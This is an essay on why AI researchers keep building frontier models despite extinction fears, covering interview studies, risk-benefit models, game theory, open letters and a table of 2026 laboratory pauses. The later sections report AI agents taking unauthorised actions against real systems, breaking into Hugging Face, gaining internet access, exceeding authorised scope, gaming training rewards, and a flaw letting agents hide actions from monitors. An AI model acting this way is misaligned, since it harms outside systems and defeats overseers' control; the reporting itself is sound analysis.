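Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed fifteen researchers for 30 to 80 minutes each about human-made risks of worldwide loss of life and damage to civilisation, a broader category than existential risk. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams started with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked those contacts for more names, and then looked for interviewees who would fill gaps in seniority, research area, location, gender and policy experience.

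Nathan and Hyams then attached labels, or codes, to passages in the transcripts, and revised the codes as they reread. Interviewees had used different words for the idea that scientists stay neutral, for example, so they made it a broad code covering two narrower ones, on scientists as engineers and on the urge to create. One of them did the main analysis, and the other checked and challenged it. They ended up with four themes: the engineering mindset, self-government, incentives, and norms and persuasion.

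The engineering mindset is a strong curiosity about how things work that leaves little interest in policy. One AI researcher was happiest "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". Another would have preferred never to think about policy, finding it "boring and distressing". An epidemiologist agreed that governance mattered but saw it as other people's passion. All three treated interest in governance as a matter of taste. Hinton expressed the same curiosity when he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Such curiosity can keep someone working even if they don't believe the work is safe. One interviewee thought the joy of discovery was so powerful that researchers would find some reason to continue any line of work, however dangerous.

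The interviewees discussed governance ideas such as screening DNA orders and changing what journals publish, but they tended to worry about fields next to their own. A researcher who had watched DNA synthesis companies develop safety norms was "amazed" that people designing new proteins had none. A computer scientist said that the people developing AGI know someone will have to build institutions and laws to control it, but think "it's somebody else's job". Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after the dilemma about whether to control a technology early or late. The researchers who could steer a technology at an early stage don't use their influence, while those who would like to steer it work in neighboring fields and have little influence over it.

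Interviewees also tended to describe themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. They may have been right, since people who care about governance are more likely to agree to an interview about it. Or researchers may care more than they admit to one another. AI Impacts' anonymous surveys found far more concern about extinction than researchers used to express in public, which gives the second explanation some support. If it is correct, some researchers stay quiet partly because they underestimate how much their colleagues care.

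An AI researcher said self-government was "the only thing that seems to be happening" in the field, and a biologist complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Several interviewees saw a model in the gene-synthesis companies' consortium, which is largely voluntary and covers about 80% of orders. One of its founders had to counter the argument that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a client who then released it. Interviewees doubted that anything like the 1975 Asilomar agreement could happen again. One thought that biologists had "walked away with the notion that there was nothing to worry about", because recombinant DNA had turned out to be quite safe. Biologists who remember their past alarm as a mistake will find it harder to take the next one seriously.

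AI researchers have tried milder forms of self-regulation. Sundaram notes that from 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to describe the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work. Authors can meet this requirement without changing their research.

Interviewees most often cited money to explain how researchers behave. Several said that technical work pays best and therefore attracts the best problem-solvers. One described a brain drain from Washington to California, in which technical people who had become interested in policy returned to research for the salary. Interviewees were less critical of universities. When the interviewer pressed a senior academic with a role in a company's AI development on how to make the technology safer now, the academic hesitated and then suggested "you could regulate big tech". Incentives can also favour caution. A microbiologist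 pointed out that scientists who break the rules don't get funded. NIH enforced its rules on recombinant DNA in the same way.

The last theme covers points that don't fall under self-interest. Interviewees thought that a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 could change a field's culture quickly. They also said that funders prefer "sexier" research. One wanted a way to predict what a DNA sequence might do, which would help screen orders, but thought the work too boring to attract support. Several described AI safety as a separate community from AI research, and one said that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. A few credited effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, with keeping some researchers engaged with the subject.

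Only seven or eight of the interviewees worked on AI, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim the sample represents anyone else. Four-fifths worked in the United States and the rest in EU countries, so none worked in China. The journal received the paper in January 2021, so the interviews almost certainly took place before ChatGPT existed. The interviews are good evidence that some senior researchers have these motives, but not of how common each motive is today.

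### Leaving the risk to specialists

Some of Gates's interviewees said that alignment wasn't their problem because they had other skills, though Field's survey suggests that only a minority of researchers think the danger is entirely other people's responsibility. Dividing the work this way can be sensible. Chemists who design medicines don't run the final safety trials themselves, and patients are probably better off for it. But this division protects people only if the safety specialists can stop the product. Drug regulators can refuse to approve a medicine, whereas alignment researchers in a separate community can only publish their concerns. Researchers who leave the risk to them should therefore at least want them to have more power.

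### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

Some researchers argue that strong AI would save or improve an enormous number of lives, that many people will suffer or die without it, and that the chance of catastrophe is small enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He argues partly from experience, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

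Nick Bostrom, who did so much to spread the worry about superintelligence, has put numbers on the gamble. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day anyway. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

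(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to one in three.

This model compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives each person an 80% chance of a very long life. If 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years, launching next year gives each person a 97.5% chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well. Waiting is then better if the risk falls below about 18% within the year. The actual death rate of 170,000 people a day is less than 1% of the population a year. At that rate, waiting a year is better if it reduces the risk by more than about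 0.6 percentage points.

Bostrom's version of the argument supports continuing to build. In his models of timing, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and immediate launch is best when the initial risk is low. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom says existential risk becomes a central concern once those generations count too. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration and forget its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's perspective is correct, only that it may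 be part of a more plausible view. Häggström called the accelerationism he found in both Bostrom's and Amodei's writing abhorrent in present circumstances.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of humankind and is realistically averse to risk. This planner may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated. The result assumes a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, so abundance can improve people's lives only so much, while extinction takes away everything. If there is no ceiling, a rich enough future can outweigh the danger, though the planner would still give up a great deal to reduce it. Two researchers who agree on the probability of extinction could therefore still disagree about whether to continue, because they disagree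 about whose lives count and how much better life could get.

Even a good gamble needs the consent of the people whose lives are at stake. Bostrom's heart patient decides about their own operation, but AI developers are risking the lives of eight billion other people, most of whom nobody has asked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed like this about its safety. Some people have explicitly refused consent. AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence, though the signatories chose themselves and so may not represent the public.

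A defender of AI development can reply that nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and that stopping would also impose a decision on others, such as patients who would gladly take the risk for a cure. Democracies usually settle such conflicts through elected governments, and Amodei agrees that society "must have a say". But if governments should decide, researchers should present the benefits to voters, not treat them as permission to go ahead before voters have chosen. The idea of leaving the decision to the public seems unfamiliar to many scientists. Nathan and Hyams found that interviewees hardly ever mentioned the people a technology affects when they talked about governing it. One AI researcher, when asked whether those people might govern it themselves, was in favour but struggled to think how it could happen.

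### Whether someone else would do the work

A researcher can accept all these objections and still argue that stopping would achieve nothing, because someone else would soon do the same work and the world would face the same danger. On this view, nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that changes nothing. Amodei applies this reasoning to countries when he writes that not building AI may simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories accepted a version of the argument by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

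The argument that someone else would do the work has some historical support, since Boyer and Cohen went ahead with recombinant DNA after Berg had held back. But a replacement is seldom immediate or equally good. Laboratories would be unlikely to pay leading researchers so much if they could easily replace them, and hiring someone to fill one post leaves another empty. The replacement may also be less careful, which is a reason to stay, though a less productive one would slow the work, which is a reason to leave.

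The argument also applies only to someone who stops alone. Nobody is known to have overtaken the biologists when they all stopped together in 1974. If every laboratory continues because the others would, the laboratories together create the competition that each cites as its excuse. Researchers who believe that resigning would be pointless can stay without contradicting themselves, but they then have strong reason to support an agreement that would make everyone stop at once.

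Many researchers seem to accept this. In their statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that the wording was careful and slightly vague. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that a change of pace may prove necessary and would need preparation, so having the option was obviously good.

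### Whether a careful developer is better than a careless one

Researchers at companies that emphasise safety often make a more ambitious claim, which is that their work reduces the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a detailed version. He recalls that the lack of easy answers about AI's risks raised the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the risk was not a fixed probability, because it depends on what developers and governments do. His argument needs five premises:

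1. Somebody will build strong AI.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how carefully people build it.
3. A careful company can stay near the frontier without giving up its care.
4. Its example makes other companies more careful.
5. These gains are greater than the harm the company does by speeding up the field.

Amodei supports the fourth premise with an example from recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

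The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Amodei admits that although his strategy works better when the careful company leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't justify the faster race. He also argues that Anthropic could set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

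The third premise is open to doubt because a careful company needs money. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. He thinks trusting the industry to regulate itself is a mistake. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't.

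Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, which added another competitor to the race. In its charter, OpenAI tries to deal with this problem by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, according to the passage reproduced in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Anyone who wants a careful developer to win, whichever company it is, should be prepared to make and keep a promise like that. A laboratory that never finds a rival careful enough to help probably has other reasons for wanting to win.

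The argument that careful people should be the ones to develop AI also conflicts with the claim that someone else would do the same work. If a replacement would do exactly what the researcher does, the researcher's care makes no difference. People can reconcile the two by saying that strong AI will arrive at about the same time whoever builds it, but that some developers would make it safer than others would. This gives them a reason to work on safety, but much less reason to make AI more capable, unless their influence over safety depends on doing so.

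### Whether safety research needs capable models

Safety researchers also work at frontier laboratories because, they say, some dangers appear only in capable models, so someone has to build such models before anyone can study the dangers and find remedies. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study alignment then would have been like trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work at Anthropic, is also organised around how capable the company's strongest models are, and places most of the work in the period before they transform the economy.

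The argument is correct about some dangers. For example, nobody could have studied how AI agents break out of a test environment before agents could do it. But if there is already a great deal to learn from present models, researchers could spend years studying them before anyone needs to build a more capable one. Amodei himself now partly accepts this conclusion. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment.

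The argument also doesn't show that safety researchers must help make models more capable. They need access to the models, which a company can give to outsiders. Anthropic has begun to give it to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but don't belong to it. Even with access, researchers may not be able to answer their safety questions. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, supported the employees' statement partly because researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

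Another objection is that safety research may make the eventual disaster worse. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall sooner or later. Equipment that delays the fall only lets the climber fall from higher up. Similarly, safety measures that prevent small failures might let developers build and rely on much more powerful systems before a large one occurs. The objection is strong only if disaster is more or less inevitable. Equipment that might get the climber safely to the top is well worth having, and so is safety research that might solve the problem. Even then, safety work can encourage people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, so its benefits depend partly on whether developers use it to go slower or faster.

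### Why a laboratory can warn, continue and ask for rules

A laboratory that warns of extinction while building more capable models may be sincere, even though it looks hypocritical and its requests for regulation can make it look worse. A simple game shows how. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation by its standard name, a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories can each pause or continue. Each number represents how good an outcome is for a laboratory, counting everything it cares about, including safety and profit.

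| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

By continuing, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had paused.

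A rule that made both laboratories pause would raise each one's result from 2 to 3. So a laboratory can truthfully say that the race is too dangerous, continue racing because pausing alone would make things worse for it, and ask a government to stop everyone. A penalty would also work. Losing 1.5 points for continuing would reduce a laboratory's result from 4 to 2.5 if the other paused and from 2 to 0.5 if the other continued, so each would do better by pausing whatever the other did.

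The result changes if continuing alone is very dangerous. The people at the leading laboratory would die too if they lost control of their system, so suppose that continuing alone is worth only 2.5. If B pauses, A now does better to pause as well, because 3 is more than 2.5. If B continues, A still does better to continue, because 2 is more than 1. Mutual pausing is now stable, as is mutual continuing, because neither laboratory would do better by changing its choice alone. The outcome therefore depends on trust. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will pause, pausing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average, and continuing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pausing is better when *p* is more than two-thirds.

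In this second game, the laboratories need a way to check on each other more than they need a penalty. One purpose of embedded evaluators is to provide that check, and Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. A laboratory that believes its own most alarming warnings should think it is playing the second game, and should be willing to pause if it is confident that its rivals will too.

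A laboratory's belief that it is the careful one can turn the second game back into the first. Suppose A thinks it could safely continue alone but B could not, while B thinks the reverse. Each then values continuing alone at 4, regardless of the real danger. Even if both are sincere, neither will keep to a mutual pause without enforcement.

Real laboratories also face more than one rival. Axios reports a fear that a slowdown in the United States would give the lead to China, where developers of freely downloadable models are catching up. If a rule doesn't cover every serious competitor, those left out can still get the payoff of 4. But laboratories deal with each other repeatedly, so one can pause for a month, see whether the others follow, and resume if they don't.

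In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). A laboratory's response is a fair test of whether it wants a common slowdown. Refusal would not prove bad faith, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop a product. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. But a laboratory facing that obstacle can publish the agreement it would sign and ask for legal permission.

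### Telling reasons from rationalisations

A researcher's argument for continuing is a rationalisation if, were it to fail, they would look for another argument instead of changing course. People on both sides accuse their opponents of rationalising. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records six speakers who blame complacency and denial for delays to safety work. Part of their charge is that researchers deceive or censor themselves because the danger is unsettling. Another speaker attributes the warnings about AI to men's anxiety about status. A person's conduct can be evidence of whether they are rationalising, but these general accusations are not.

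Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from, and began to call for a slower pace after they became worth studying. Someone who meant the original argument would do this. But by 2026 his company, Anthropic, was ahead, and he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A chief executive who wanted to protect a lead might have said the same thing. If Amodei continued to support the slowdown after Anthropic had fallen behind, that would suggest he meant the original argument.

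Researchers who stay at a laboratory only because resigning would achieve nothing cannot give the same reason for refusing to support a joint slowdown. By one count based on LinkedIn profiles, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed the employees' statement by the evening of 28 July, including almost 10% at Anthropic. The rest were not necessarily insincere, since many were not researchers and some had probably not seen the statement. A copy of the list saved the same day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but nearly a quarter of signatories still withheld their names, so even this small act may have seemed risky for their careers.

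Comparing Anthropic's employees with researchers who have no money at stake could also help show whether self-interest explains the appeal of the case for a careful developer. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation if both groups find the case equally convincing, but a more likely one if almost all its supporters own shares in AI companies. Questioning the same people before and after they accept a job at a laboratory would be a better test, because people who already agree with a laboratory are more likely to join it.

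One could also survey researchers, asking why they continue and then whether they would still continue if that reason were false, for instance if nobody would replace them or if their company were no more careful than its rivals. Those who said they would continue anyway would have shown that the reason they gave was not what kept them there, although those who said they would stop might be wrong about themselves.

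## What changed in practice as the risk came to seem nearer

If researchers accepted no constraints because they thought strong AI was far off, we would expect them to have accepted some as their timelines shortened. If they kept working because of competition, curiosity and hoped-for benefits, shorter timelines should have changed little. If they respond mainly to harm they can see, restrictions should follow accidents, regardless of forecasts.

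These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a more capable model brings strong AI closer and also does more damage when it goes wrong. But the AI Impacts forecasts shortened most between 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The three years in between are the most useful evidence, because strong AI seemed much nearer and nothing so alarming had happened yet.

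### Researchers who changed their own work

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, soon after concluding that strong AI might be near. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. But he was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so his departure probably did more to free him to speak than to slow any research.

Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila is the Quebec AI institute he founded). He then moved his research towards safety, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems without goals of their own. No accident had prompted him, but he had come to think that strong AI might be only a few years away. Bengio is the best example of a researcher for whom the risk's apparent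 distance seems to have been the real reason for not acting sooner.

Resignations from the laboratories are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he kept working in AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four more people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Whatever their reasons, when people in such jobs leave, the laboratory loses safety staff but keeps the people who make its models more capable.

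Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train more capable AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. He announced his resignation on 7 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reports that his main worry was AI that improves itself.

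According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity there would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. He still gave up something substantial. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that any company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Because this was a forecast, his case supports the idea that the nearness of the risk matters. It also supports the idea that harm matters, because he pointed to the summer's accidents as signs of the danger.

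Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon the next day. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) reports that two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. All three still worked at Anthropic when they wrote. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that the more senior employees are, the more worried they are.

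Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone within about a decade, so that belief can't explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, but their jobs may. Hubinger works on making AI safer and can reasonably think that leaving would make things worse. Someone in pretraining must rely on the weaker argument that a careful company should stay near the front of the field. In the same week, Paul Christiano, who also fears losing control of superintelligence, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

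Coxon urged other laboratory researchers not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'". It is unclear how many took his advice, but his post had more than 115 million views within days, and politicians of both US parties responded within about 48 hours.

### What researchers asked for in 2023 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they didn't agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter lists 31,810 signatures.

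Acknowledgement of the risk grew quickly in 2023, but no frontier laboratory announced such a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was placing his hopes in a British government summit, and that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

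For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". People signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, or, as one neuroethicist put it, to give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, said many people think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". This was a course paper with a small, self-selected sample and no peer review, but it gives good reason not to count each signature as a demand to stop.

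Experts were more willing to support a pause that depended on evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed it on the first day, and more than 1,300 by September. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any laboratory to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

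The signatories wanted different things. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces some of their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive, while a colleague was "not in favor of stopping". Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder to find. Anyone who feels this way could stop looking for such improvements, but colleagues and rivals would carry on.

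The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to stop, and most of its signatories worked elsewhere. According to AI Safety Newsletter, the 2025 open letter on superintelligence asked for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The employees who made a public request in 2026 asked for much less than either letter, although their own work was in question. Their employers endorsed the request, whereas none of the leading companies endorsed the pause letter in 2023.

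The Hugging Face break-in probably encouraged people to sign, but the idea was older. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI revealed the break-in, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It was acting on a forecast. Axios reports that the company warned at the same time that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

### What the laboratories stopped and restarted

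In February 2026, well after timelines had shortened, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles increasingly dangerous models. Semafor reported the change that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy also added risk reports and safety roadmaps. No accident prompted the revision, and it has no end date. A company has more to lose by stopping when strong AI seems close, and this revision is the clearest evidence against the idea that constraint grows as strong AI gets nearer.

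From April onwards, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work several times. Most of the stoppages affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. The table draws mainly on the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on later press reports.

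| Company and date (2026) | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks, some of which taught models to cheat | Changes to the tasks in use | About a month | Repaired tasks returned after review |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Training resumed under tighter controls, with some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
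| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks | The tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
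| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Indefinitely | OpenAI had released a later version, 6.2, by 26 November |
| Anthropic, November | The company's own higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January |

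OpenAI's summer pause was fairly narrow, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra six days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the pause led to a lasting requirement that OpenAI monitor its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

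OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August because tests could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The company's rules, first published in 2023, required better safeguards at that level of risk. In this case, a precaution written well in advance delayed a valuable product by up to four weeks, though OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

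Anthropic's freeze in April also came before the public accidents, but Anthropic was responding to harm it had found in its own training runs. In February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and by spring it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

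After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

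OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The company gave up a product launch, but thezvi's *AI #196* mentions the release of Astra 6.2 less than two months later. Pausing may mean no more than a short delay like this one. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

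Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). He proposed embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but the essay did not stop any training.

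In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, and longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. "This delay was not caused by any safety incidents," he wrote, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

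Of everything the laboratories did in 2026, this delay best fits the idea that nearness matters, because Anthropic acted alone, before an accident, and on the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Self-interest could explain this delay too. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, and *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, suggests that a slower pace could please shareholders. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion that the company spent on computing in the first half of the year went on serving paying customers. But a company that only wanted to save money could have cut its research budget without promising to extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready.

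OpenAI answered within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence should exceed human ability. Earlier in November, it had published figures on how its pretraining had improved and suggested that companies use such figures to measure the pace of progress. Neither proposal restricted anything by itself.

All of these delays were short. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, a complete halt of six weeks delays progress by roughly a third of a doubling, and one of 11 days by less than a tenth. By contrast, the biologists of 1974 stopped for seven months, along with everyone else in their field.

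These were also company decisions, so a researcher whose training run is on hold has not necessarily chosen restraint and may be annoyed by the delay. Some staff evidently wanted more caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, said in August that there was "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than researchers first thought. But Shipper is an outsider, and the companies have not published how their employees felt or whether anyone refused particular work.

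### Academic researchers

Most academics have never trained a frontier model, so a pause at OpenAI or Anthropic does not affect what they do. The closest thing to a constraint on their work has been the impact statement that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2020, as Sundaram describes. The statement came before ChatGPT, so the large change in timelines can't have caused it.

The requirement to write about a paper's impact did not get stricter as strong AI came to seem nearer. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its separate impact statement with a checklist. When ICML asked for impact statements in 2024, its instructions included a ready-made sentence that authors could paste in if they felt that none of the consequences of their work needed highlighting. Impact statements may still make some people think, but they serve more to acknowledge risk than to constrain research.

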